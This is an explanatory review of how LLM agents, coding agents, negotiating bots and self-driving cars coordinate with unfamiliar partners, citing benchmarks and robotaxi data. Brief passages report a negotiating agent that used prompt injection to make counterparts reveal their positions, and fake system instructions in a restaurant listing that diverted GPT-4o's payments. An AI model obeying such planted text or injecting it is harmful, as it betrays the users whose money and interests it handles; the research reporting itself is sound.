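If Alice and Bob had agreed that "on" means cat, they would score 10 every time. Agreeing that "on" means dog would work equally well, and nothing in the game favours either code. Without an agreement, Bob reads the light correctly half the time, so signalling scores 0 on average, while removing the wall always scores 5. If Alice thinks Bob will read her signal correctly with probability q, its expected score is 20q − 10, so she should use it only if q is above 75%.

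Gemini 3 Pro used the light every time, with "on" for cat. This worked well with copies of itself but badly with other partners. In one game, playing Alice, it reasoned that neither code was inherently better, then chose one anyway as the usual mapping. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention and guessed wrong, without considering the option of declining to guess.

Three other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral 14B, turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played correctly by removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess as Bob when they got only a signal.

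Rewording the game changed how the models played but not their scores. GPT models removed the wall more often when the choice was between a red and a blue light. Some models justified their code by alphabetical order, which depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This could have let them settle on whatever code they both found natural, but it doesn't help a model that has no consistent code to share. Coordination got worse, with GPT-5.2 removing the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It mostly switched the light on regardless of the animal.

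### Other games, and programs that meet other programs

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also played nine small games with copies of themselves. Hayler and colleagues judged both models unreliable in seven of them, with failure rates between 4% and 53%. One exception was a game set in a tunnel with a stretch wide enough for only one agent, modelled on the two Waymo cars at a narrow passage. Both models nearly always got through, though GPT-5.2 took more steps than Grok.

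In a different set-up, a model writes a program that plays both roles. Companies may well use language models this way in robots, since running a finished program is faster and cheaper than consulting a model at every move. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote programs for the games. The table shows their average scores when a program played with itself, with another program by the same model, and with a program by a different model.

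| Game | Reference score | One program, both roles | Two programs, same model | Two programs, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 by playing safe | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ten rounds of a similar game | 50 by playing safe | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Narrow tunnel (a point lost per step) | −5, the best score by any program | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| A small card game with two equally good codes | 8 by playing safe | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

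The tunnel shows how a program can pass every test its developer runs and still fail on the road. Each program that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote got both players through with a loss of 5 points when it controlled both of them. When its separately written programs were paired with each other, the average loss was 68, because two pairings stayed stuck until each had lost 100 points and the third lost only 5. Three real robotaxis have also ended up in a standoff.

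Programs can also use the meaning of words to coordinate without arranging a convention beforehand. In the small card game, nearly all the programs matched the letters A and C to cards 1 and 2 in alphabetical order, and so scored higher than they would have by playing safe. Programs trained with traditional methods, which ignore the meaning of labels, play safe in that game and score lower. In another game, where one player has to hint at a card by showing a related one, models choosing their own moves did about as well as people. But when alphabetical order suggested one answer and a different answer scored higher, the programs split between the two and coordinated worse.

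### Does a more capable model make a better stranger?

More reasoning made some smaller models worse at Cat and Dog. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.2 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.9 at its highest, because longer reasoning more often led it to conclude that a shared code existed. Newer and larger models improved with more reasoning. This table gives the share of games in which each model removed the wall when playing Alice.

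| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol played this role far worse than the older GPT-5.2, and the very large Qwen3-Max-Thinking played it worse than the much smaller Qwen3-14B. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 with every partner in a later test by removing the wall each time, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had always gambled on the light. Hayler and colleagues call the relationship mixed, which seems right. General progress hasn't reliably fixed this weakness, but the sharp rise for Claude Opus 5 suggests that it can.

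Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about capability in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. Their coding agents write a program for playing a game, then improve it using only the results of self-play. They set the best results so far on Yokai, a cooperative game, and on Overcooked V2, a version of the kitchen game redesigned to test zero-shot coordination. Chirra and colleagues credit the improvement to the growing general ability of language models. Their agents could test and refine their programs, whereas the programs in Hayler and colleagues' games came from a single attempt. Even with record cross-play results, the agents may still do worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves.

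### A shared page of principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles, which they call a *coordination-friendly definition*, and give it to all their agents. Their own version tells an agent to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To find such actions, the agent checks whether an equivalent code could replace the signal or the two players could swap roles without changing anything. If so, it should do something else. In Cat and Dog, signaling with the light fails the check because "on" could just as well mean the other animal, while removing the wall passes.

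The text worked very well in that game. With it, four models in all sixteen pairings scored exactly 5 in every game. Worked examples of good coordination in other games didn't produce reliable results. Across the nine small games, the text reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less for models writing programs, which followed the principles but often overlooked unusual situations.

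The text also made the models too cautious in the ten-round game, where players can use the first rounds to work out a code and then benefit from it. Without the text, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, both paid to reveal the answer in every round and scored 50.

In another game, two players cross a fragile bridge, which collapses with a loss of 1,000 points if both stay on it too long. With the text, Grok's failures rose from 14% to 30% of games because each player waited for the other to go. Its average loss still shrank from 150 points to 16, since a long wait loses far fewer points than a collapse. The larger crash penalty on the narrow street had the same effect. Hayler and colleagues prefer this kind of failure to overconfident signalling, which is sensible for most machines that could hurt somebody.

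They also had a language model evolve a better text by proposing versions and keeping those that improved cross-play in two games. The resulting text is about a third as long as the original and tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible readings by the partner. It gave Grok better results than the handwritten version, but neither text raised scores in a cut-down version of Hanabi. Most failures there came from one player assuming a convention that the other didn't follow, and telling both to avoid arbitrary conventions doesn't give them a common one.

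Human Hanabi players often agree on conventions without ever having practised together. Chirra and colleagues wrote those conventions out in plain language for their coding agents, which then did better than earlier methods when paired with a bot called Will-Hanabi. Using the agents' programs to steer self-play training gave the highest scores yet, both with that bot and with others trained on records of human games.

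## Benchmarks in which agents negotiate in words

Alice could only switch a light on or off, so she had no way to tell Bob what the light meant. Other tests let language models say whatever they like to each other and score the agreement they reach. In most of these tests, the models bargain over money. In a few, they control simulated cars or robots and discuss who should go first.

### A price between two limits

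Suppose a buyer will pay up to $100 for a used table and the seller will accept $60 or more. Each knows only their own limit. They send each other offers in ordinary sentences until one of them accepts or walks away. If they settle on $75, the seller gets $15 more than her minimum and the buyer pays $25 less than his maximum.

A benchmark can simply record that the buyer and seller reached a deal. It can also calculate their joint gain, which is $40 at any price between their two limits, and each side's share, which is 37.5% for the seller. Counting deals alone would be misleading because if the seller's limit were $110, no price would suit both sides and the right outcome would be to walk away.

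The joint gain is harder to realise when the agents have more than one thing to settle. Suppose fast delivery is worth $20 to the buyer and costs the seller $5. Including it raises the joint gain by $15, to $55, but the buyer and seller will find that deal only if they learn something about each other's priorities.

Delay can also reduce the gain from a deal. If every extra round of offers shrinks the gain by a tenth, a deal in the third round leaves only $32.40 of the original $40. Two rational bargainers who knew each other's limits would avoid this loss. The first mover would offer the other side exactly what it could get by refusing and making the next offer, and the other side would accept at once. If the first mover's share of the gain is x, then x = 1 − 0.9x, which gives about 53%. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) bases an efficiency score on this result, which the economist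 Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982.

### Tournaments and a supply chain

According to *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), an annual contest for negotiating programs began in 2010, in which the programs had a fixed list of issues and each side had a private scoring rule. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an open-source platform on which language models bargain with one another. One of its games is a multi-turn version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse.

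In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger contest, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The contest scored agents on the value they claimed, the joint value, the impression they left on their counterparts and the number of turns. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the contest compared instructions and offers little evidence about which models negotiate well.

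Agents with friendlier instructions reached deals more often but got less from each deal than assertive agents. In the tenancy and job cases, they still earned more overall because they reached more deals. The winning agent prepared at length before each negotiation and reached a deal in 81% of them. The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, hiding commands in its messages that made counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. Those counterparts rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with.

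*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares the results of language models bargaining over supply contracts with private information to what game theory predicts for rational agents.

| | Language models | Rational benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds to agree | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible joint gain | 95.4% | 100% |
| The same share after subtracting for delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

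The models nearly always reached agreement on good terms, but they lost far more by talking too long than by accepting bad terms. More capable models achieved more of the possible gain and were less likely to sign contracts that left them worse off. In the information-sharing game, by contrast, o3 was a worse partner than o3-mini despite being more capable.

### A market full of agents

Benchmarks in which agents bargain in pairs don't test how an agent chooses whom to bargain with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), built at Microsoft, simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent can search, send messages, receive priced offers and pay. The customer gains only if the order includes every item and amenity they asked for, and the gain is the order's value minus its price.

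When the software gave each shopping agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and longer lists of search results lowered their performance further. Going from 3 results to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

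The models also accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a business would gain more from replying quickly than from improving what it sells. Some models were easy to manipulate. Fake system instructions in a restaurant's description often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to that restaurant, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

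These models are at least a year old. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* describes a November 2026 tournament that puts language models in the same market as hand-written and trained negotiating programs, and varies which side faces scarcity.

### Cars that discuss who goes first

In *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), simulated cars negotiate in English. The test has 46 routes through intersections, merges and lane changes, with two to eight cars whose paths conflict. Cars that are likely to collide form a group and take turns sending messages of at most 18 words. For example, a car might say that it will slow down and ask another to go faster. A language model then sums up what each car has agreed to do. An evaluator scores the plan for safety, progress and agreement, and the cars talk again if the score is too low. Meanwhile, a separate, faster program keeps each car driving.

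Without negotiation, the cars covered 96% of the distance but kept colliding, and they succeeded on 13% of the routes. With the full system, which sorts the cars into groups before they negotiate, they succeeded on 80%. When the cars negotiated without being grouped first, they kept stopping, covered a tenth of the distance and never succeeded.

A baseline that follows ordinary traffic rules and doesn't talk is the more telling comparison. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) left this baseline out of *CoLMIN*, which tests a successor on the same benchmark, but their results can be compared with it. Each car in their system proposes several plans at once, because they had noticed that cars with a single plan tend to stick to it, each expecting the other to yield.

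| Share of routes completed without fault | Traffic rules | CoLMDriver | CoLMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 72% | 72% | 78% |
| Merges | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| Lane changes | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| All routes | 72% | 80% | 81% |
| Intersections, with other traffic | 50% | 44% | 53% |
| Merges, with other traffic | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Lane changes, with other traffic | 13% | 50% | 63% |
| All routes, with other traffic | 57% | 63% | 67% |

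Talking helped mainly with lane changes, and the benchmark has only eight lane-change routes. At intersections and merges, where traffic law already determines who yields, rules did about as well as conversation. CoLMDriver's messages also depend on such rules. The instructions to its language model require merging cars to yield to cars going straight, and cars turning left to yield to cars going straight or right.

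*CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) more directly compared cars that could send messages with cars that could not. Every half second of simulated time, GPT-4o-mini chose each car's action and, if the car could send one, a message. Some cars had no training, others drove practice runs and reviewed their own mistakes, and a third group also discussed failures together afterwards. The table gives the share of cars that collided.

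| | Untrained, silent | Untrained, talking | Reviewed alone, silent | Reviewed alone, talking | Reviewed together, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 90% | 88% | 33% | 56% | 3% |
| Highway merge | 100% | 67% | 15% | 20% | 7% |
| Highway exit | 33% | 53% | 33% | 54% | 18% |

Messages helped untrained cars at the merge but hurt them at the exit. Some messages were unhelpful, and others made sense but the cars didn't drive accordingly. GPT-5.2 showed the same mismatch at the philosophers' table. In the overtaking test, among cars that had reviewed their mistakes alone, about 30% of the silent ones ran out of time, compared with 1% of the talking ones. Messages seem to have replaced standoffs with collisions in this test, though results varied widely between the three training runs.

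Joint review gave the lowest collision rate in all three situations. Cui and colleagues did not test it on cars that sent no messages, so the agreed strategies may explain its success as much as the messages do. After joint review, the cars' messages in some situations were little more than "hold" and "go". Messages were more clearly useful for telling a driver about something she can't see, such as a car hidden behind a truck.

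Robots can also use language to follow priorities that somebody else sets. In *FACA* (2025), robots in a cramped space received new priorities while moving. They arrived in the right order in all 100 simulations when they used a language model, and in none when they didn't. The simulations tested whether robots obey a ranking, which is easier than agreeing on one.

### Seconds to think

In *DynaHMRC* (2026), the robots took about a thousandth of a second to send a message. A small language model took much longer to reply, roughly 2 to 6 seconds on a desktop graphics card and 7 to 20 seconds on a computer suited to use on board the robot.

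Huang and colleagues raised the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 34% to 86%, but the average negotiation lengthened from 8.1 to 9.5 seconds. Two cars approaching each other at 30 km/h each would meet in about six seconds if they first saw each other 100 metres apart, so an average negotiation would not finish in time. The main results leave out the time the models spent replying, which gave the cars in the test an advantage. When Liu and colleagues counted it, the driving score fell by 6.6%, and Huang and colleagues report a 3% drop. Both tested this only on merges, the easiest type of route.

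Small delays matter once a car is committed to a manoeuvre. *LAVQA* (2025) tested a car that depends on delayed answers to questions about the scene. Even with software designed to compensate for the delay, the collision rate on right turns rose from 9% to 73% as the delay grew from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

One remedy for slow replies is to query the model earlier. *LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) uses a single language model to assign right of way at a simulated intersection without lights. The system queries the model when a car is 400 metres away and applies the answer at 200 metres, which leaves 14 seconds at 50 km/h. The five models tested replied in 1.6 to 5.2 seconds on average. The system also reuses earlier answers for similar situations, so it seldom has to wait. In near-saturated traffic, it cut average waiting time by 93% compared with fixed-cycle lights. But as with a traffic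 light, one controller decides and all the cars obey.

Indoor robots can move slowly to give a language model time to reply, but few people would accept such low speeds from a car or a delivery robot. The robot in *One Agent to Guide Them All* (2026) travels at 0.1 metres a second and takes 5 to 10 seconds to reach its next waypoint, so GPT-5.1's average reply time of 5.4 seconds is usually acceptable.

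A third approach is to do the reasoning in advance. Cui and colleagues' cars originally needed about 10 seconds of real time for each half-second decision. A small model trained to imitate them took 0.14 to 0.45 seconds and collided no more often, though it was too cautious in some safe situations. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) got a decision every quarter of a second by having the model choose between fixed options instead of writing text. In simulated merges, collisions dropped from 26.0% to 2.4% when the model also received a forecast of how nearby vehicles would move after each possible action. Those cars exchanged no messages, so better prediction may provide at least some of the benefit of talking.

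### No way to leave the table

Vaccaro and colleagues told their agents that they could walk away. A buyer negotiating for a table can do so, keep his money and look for another table, but a driver who breaks off a negotiation on a narrow street is still on the street with the other car. The closest he can come to walking away is to stop. A stopped car blocks the road, though, and a stopped robot can still be in a collision. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026), a simulated robot shared corridors with pedestrians who never gave way. It never hit anyone while moving, but in 23% of 63,000 missions somebody walked into it after it had stopped.

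Designers therefore have to decide what happens when agents fail to agree. After three rounds without agreement, Huang and colleagues' cars use the best-scoring plan so far. Sinishaw and colleagues' robots, which choose simultaneously, fall back on a rule that favours the lowest-numbered robot. Such a default is a convention, so it works only if every agent has it.

The bargaining score that subtracts for delay is the most relevant to shared space. A deal rate of 99% suggests that models can agree when both sides benefit, but most of those deals would have come too late at a junction. Each side's share matters much less, because going second on the narrow street is still better than a standoff or a crash. Accepting the first workable offer is therefore sensible on the road, although it is a weakness in a market.

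The bargaining studies expose a risk that the driving tests leave out. All the talking cars were built to cooperate, and each test used one developer's system throughout, so no car had a reason to lie or a different idea of what "hold" meant. Cars with different owners might lie or interpret the word differently. CoLMDriver's instructions tell cars to let vehicles in an emergency go first, so a car that falsely announced one might be treated like an ambulance. Words also reach only vehicles equipped to receive them, so an automated car would still have to signal to drivers like those in Braunschweig by moving.

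## Recordings of self-driving cars meeting people at intersections

Self-driving cars record the position and speed of nearby objects several times a second, and some companies have published samples of these recordings. The recordings show how ordinary drivers and pedestrians behave, whereas developers decided what the other cars would do in the simulated tests.

### Finding the encounters

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *A conflict resolution dataset derived from Argoverse-2*, started with 250,000 clips of 11 seconds each that Argo AI's cars had recorded in six cities. They looked for pairs of road users whose paths crossed and who either came within eight metres of each other or reached the crossing point no more than five seconds apart. At least one of the two also had to change speed noticeably beforehand, because otherwise they probably had no conflict to resolve. Markkula and colleagues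 would not call every such case an interaction, because they require both sides to adjust.

This search found 5,337 crossing conflicts that involved a self-driving car and 16,094 that did not. For each one, Li and colleagues recorded who went first and the *post-encroachment time*, which is the time between one road user leaving the conflict point and the other arriving there. If a left-turning car clears the point 12.0 seconds into a clip and an oncoming car reaches it at 14.5 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 2.5 seconds. At 10 metres a second, the oncoming car would have been 25 metres away when the turning car cleared the point. The recordings don't include the lengths of vehicles, so the researchers timed the centres of the cars instead of their bumpers. If both cars in the example were 4.5 metres long and the turning car was moving at 5 metres a second, this would make the measured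 time about 0.7 seconds longer.

To measure how long the whole conflict takes, they also imagined the same encounter repeating at the same spot and calculated the shortest interval at which one pair of cars would not get in the way of the next. Subtracting the post-encroachment time leaves the part they attribute to settling who goes first. This part lasted 5.7 seconds in one clip, where a left-turning self-driving car and an oncoming human driver both slowed down, and then the self-driving car went first, although the other driver had priority. In another clip, a human driver braked at once to let the other vehicle through, but then stayed stopped for several seconds after it had gone.

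### The unprotected left turn

Most research of this kind pays special attention to the *unprotected left turn*, in which a driver turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow to stop it. She has to judge whether the gap is long enough, show that she means to go, and work out whether the oncoming driver will slow down. The turn also takes her across a pedestrian crossing. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led the Waymo team responsible for how its cars behave, told Popular Science in *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* that a car may need to "politely request" that others yield without fully committing to the turn. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) sorts driving into 21 behaviours and ranks the unprotected left turn as the most demanding for safety.

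*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tests planners on a simulated left turn across dense traffic. One planner ended in deadlock because it couldn't predict what the oncoming driver would do, and another waited for cars unnecessarily. The paper's own planner, which makes small probing movements and observes how the other driver responds, had no collisions and one deadlock in 20 runs.

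Peng, Zhu and Lenneman (2022), in *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, used a public traffic camera in Jackson, Wyoming, to study which gaps in traffic drivers consider large enough for a left turn. Working at the University of Michigan and Toyota, they collected more than 5,000 gaps that drivers had accepted or refused. Engineers usually describe gaps in seconds, but distance predicted the drivers' choices better, correctly sorting 89.8% of them compared with 83.3% for time. The researchers suspect that drivers can judge how far away an oncoming car is but not how fast it is approaching, since it only seems to grow larger. At roundabouts, where cars pass across the driver's view, time predicted drivers' choices as well as distance did.

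An oncoming car 60 metres away arrives in six seconds at 10 metres a second, but in four seconds at 15. A driver who judges by distance treats the two gaps alike. A self-driving car that measures speed accurately might take the six-second gap but not the four-second one, which could look odd to a driver waiting behind it who would have taken either.

Drivers who crept forward instead of stopping also accepted shorter gaps, so an oncoming driver can take creeping as some indication of what the turning driver will do. Snow and waiting time made no noticeable difference. All the left-turn data came from one intersection, and none of it from self-driving cars. Peng and colleagues mention self-driving cars only to explain why they did the work, citing many complaints in Phoenix and San Francisco that the cars took too long to turn left, or began to turn and then braked hard.

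### Where the extra second comes from

*Lateral conflict resolution data derived from Argoverse-2* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the Argo study, converts the shortest repeat interval into how many vehicles per lane could pass in an hour.

| How the two vehicles met | Two human drivers | Self-driving car went first | Self-driving car went second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From opposite directions, one turning across the other | 675 | 651 (−3.5%) | 563 (−16.6%) |
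| From crossing streets, leaving in crossing directions | 643 | 611 (−5.0%) | 577 (−10.3%) |
| From crossing streets, leaving in opposite directions | 617 | 593 (−3.9%) | 572 (−7.3%) |
| All crossing conflicts | 663 | 634 (−4.3%) | 573 (−13.5%) |

The 2023 version put the average loss at about 8.6%, assuming a self-driving car goes first half the time. None of these numbers is a measured traffic flow, because real cars don't take strict turns. The largest loss, 16.6%, is in the row that contains most unprotected left turns. That row combines turns made by the self-driving car with turns a human driver made in front of it.

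The 16.6% loss is small in seconds, since the average interval grew only from 5.5 to 6.5. The average post-encroachment time in the same kind of encounter grew from 3.25 to 4.15 seconds, so about 0.9 of the extra second came after the human driver had gone through. The time the two took to settle who went first was not significantly longer than between two human drivers. The self-driving cars also braked earlier and more gently than people did. In these cases, they seem to have lost time by leaving a wide margin rather than by failing to agree on who went first.

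Human drivers who went second behaved much the same whether the first car was automated or not. Li and colleagues suggest this is because drivers meet a given car only once at an intersection and have no time to learn how it drives. Pedestrians did adjust when a vehicle went first, reaching the point where the paths crossed an average of 3.4 seconds after a human-driven car and 3.9 seconds after a self-driving one, and some took much longer. The researchers can't tell whether these people were wary or curious. When the pedestrian went first, the self-driving car left a gap of 5.6 seconds, compared with 3.9 for a human driver.

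The study probably misses the worst waits because of how it selected encounters. It excluded any case in which a third road user had passed through the conflict area earlier in the clip, and each clip lasts only 11 seconds. People in Phoenix complained about cars that refuse one gap after another while a stream of traffic goes by, but such cars would hardly appear in the data.

### Stop signs on every side

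Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024, *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*) found about 2,600 conflicts at intersections where every approach has a stop sign and no direction has priority. The conflicts came from recordings published by Waymo and by Lyft, which was then developing its own self-driving cars. The researchers raised the cut-off for post-encroachment time, the gap between one road user leaving the conflict point and the next reaching it, from five seconds to ten because self-driving cars that went second in merges often took longer than five.

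They also calculated how hard the second vehicle would have had to brake to stop before the conflict point. A car travelling at 5 metres per second, 20 metres from the point, would have to decelerate at 5² ÷ (2 × 20), or about 0.6 metres per second squared. The table gives averages for crossing conflicts.

| | Two human drivers | Self-driving car first, human second | Human first, self-driving car second |
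|---|---|---|---|
| Post-encroachment time, Waymo recordings | 4.1 s | 3.8 s | 5.3 s |
| Post-encroachment time, Lyft recordings | 4.7 s | 3.9 s | 7.4 s |
| Braking needed, Waymo recordings | 0.53 m/s² | 0.69 m/s² | 0.39 m/s² |
| Braking needed, Lyft recordings | 0.61 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² |

Self-driving cars again left more time when they went second. Human drivers had to brake harder when they followed a self-driving car through than when they followed another person. Rahmani and colleagues think the drivers could not tell whether the car was going or yielding, so they slowed down late. But they also treat hard braking by the second driver as a sign that the first vehicle behaved aggressively, so a self-driving car that pushed in would produce the same result. Average braking was always within the 3.35 metres per second squared that Li and colleagues treat as comfortable.

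Lyft's cars left longer gaps and had to brake harder behind human drivers than Waymo's did. Rahmani and colleagues also looked for vehicles that had been on course to arrive second but went first. By their reading, people took the lead from Lyft's cars in this way more often than from Waymo's. For Waymo, they found no significant difference between encounters in which the human went first and those in which the car did. This contrast between the makes is weaker than it looks, because the measured difference for crossing conflicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 for Waymo and 0.18 for Lyft. Lyft's counted as significant and Waymo's did not because the Lyft test had far more data points.

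### How old the recordings are

Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and Argo AI closed in 2022. Waymo still operates, but Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that its public collection has held the same 103,354 clips since its release in 2021. They compared the collection with video of driverless robotaxis that they filmed from a helicopter in and around Phoenix in January 2023. The Phoenix cars behaved in ways outside the range of the older recordings, which contain too few short following distances and too little sudden braking.

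Newer software and the difference in cities are possible reasons, and the processing of the data may also matter. Waymo's program estimates each vehicle's position using later frames as well as earlier ones, which smooths out hesitant starts and abrupt stops. Rahmani and colleagues then smoothed the speeds again. These two steps removed much of the hesitation from the recordings.

*Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (Elayan and Kontar, 2025) uses recordings from overhead cameras at four intersections in Washington, D.C., so its data don't depend on the cars' own sensors. The data contain 28 tracks of automated cars, all turning left. Compared with human drivers, the automated cars began slowing for pedestrians earlier but left a shorter time gap when passing them, the opposite of what Argo's cars did. In 15 cases, an automated car entered a crosswalk while somebody was still crossing.

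The researchers also found 23 pedestrians who started to cross, slowed down and then sped up again near a turning vehicle. Nine of them were facing an automated car, a high number given how few automated cars there were. Some slowed as the car entered the intersection, although it made no sudden movements. Elayan and Kontar suggest that the car's steady speed gave no visible sign of yielding, whereas human drivers often slowed near the stop line, where a pedestrian could see it. With so few cars, this is weak evidence at most, but it is consistent with the behavior of the drivers in Braunschweig, who communicated almost entirely by how they moved.

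### Robotaxis that push forward

Waymo has since changed how its cars drive. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, said it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, he said, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck now crosses the double yellow line to pass it. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he was no longer in front of it.

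In the WUKY interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that Waymos used to yield whenever they reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car, but had become more likely to take their turn. Under the old policy, the other driver's best choice was always to go. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) raises the same concern about drivers who cut in front of automated cars, assuming these cars never contest a gap. That assumption fits the study's pre-2021 recordings better than it fits the cars Bindley describes.

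Her evidence consists of anecdotes and a company's account of its own intentions, so it doesn't show how much shorter the gaps have become. The size of the change has mattered more since November 2026, when Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country. According to Hogan, the fleet now runs mainly on local roads, where most of these meetings take place.

### A chosen margin or a missing skill

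A recording contains positions and speeds but not the reasons behind them. A car may slow before an intersection to yield, to follow a rule, or because the other driver's next move is unclear. Experiments can remove some of this uncertainty. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), people drove through an intersection with an automated car that followed one of three set policies. The researchers knew which policy the car was following but still had to infer the drivers' intentions from their reactions.

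It is also hard to tell whether a self-driving car waits because it can't read the other driver or because its makers want a wide margin. The extra second in the Argo data looks like a margin, since it came after it was settled who would go first, and Waymo's change suggests that a company can adjust some of the waiting on purpose. But a planner that predicts people badly would also brake early and wait for the road to clear, so the margin may exist to make up for weak prediction. Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that the cars lacked a skill human drivers have. One said that human drivers notice small cues, such as another car's brake lights going off, and get ready to move.

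Cautious driving doesn't guarantee safety. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, on 273 unprotected left turns. The assessment rated 92% of the collision-free runs as ultra-conservative, but the program collided in seven others. All seven began with the vehicles about a second or less from impact, and the program braked from the start, so the collisions may reflect harsh starting positions more than poor judgement.

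If a company can shorten its cars' waits at intersections without more crashes, the cars were waiting longer than necessary. If crashes rise, the longer waits were probably compensating for something the cars could not do.

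## Crash and incident records of robotaxis

Waymo studied 56.7 million *rider-only miles*, which are miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. It reported that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Drivers have to settle who goes first more often at intersections than anywhere else, so robotaxis that coordinate badly would be expected to crash there. The result is therefore evidence against the strong claim that coordination is the main bottleneck for self-driving cars.

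### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo has since extended its data to June 2026, covering a total of 271 million miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the company's count of 841 fewer injury crashes. If 841 crashes are an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

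The 1,025 is an estimate, and Waymo describes its method for such estimates on its safety data site. For its own cars, the company uses the crash reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also corrects for crashes that the police never hear about. NHTSA estimates these at 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo counts 68 recorded injury crashes as 100.

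Waymo's injury crash rate is below the benchmark with or without the correction. Over the first 127 million miles, its cars had 0.74 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.97. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.70, and the reduction would shrink from 81% to 73%. The table breaks down these injury crashes by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
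|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 198 | 8 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 76 | 44 | −42% |
| With a pedestrian | 51 | 4 | −92% |
| With a cyclist | 35 | 6 | −83% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways, as in a lane change | 34 | 8 | −76% |
| Single vehicle | 34 | 2 | −94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 24 | 5 | −80% |

Chance can't explain the gap, even with only eight intersection crashes. A fleet whose long-run average was 16 would rarely have as few as eight, and 16 would still be 92% below the benchmark.

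Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, are the closest thing in the table to failures at a solo task. The robotaxis' advantage over human drivers is about the same for these crashes (94%) as at intersections (96%), which counts against the strong claim. It doesn't settle the comparative claim, because people also crash far more often at intersections than on their own. Intersections could be much harder than empty roads for robotaxis even if their percentage advantage over people is the same at both.

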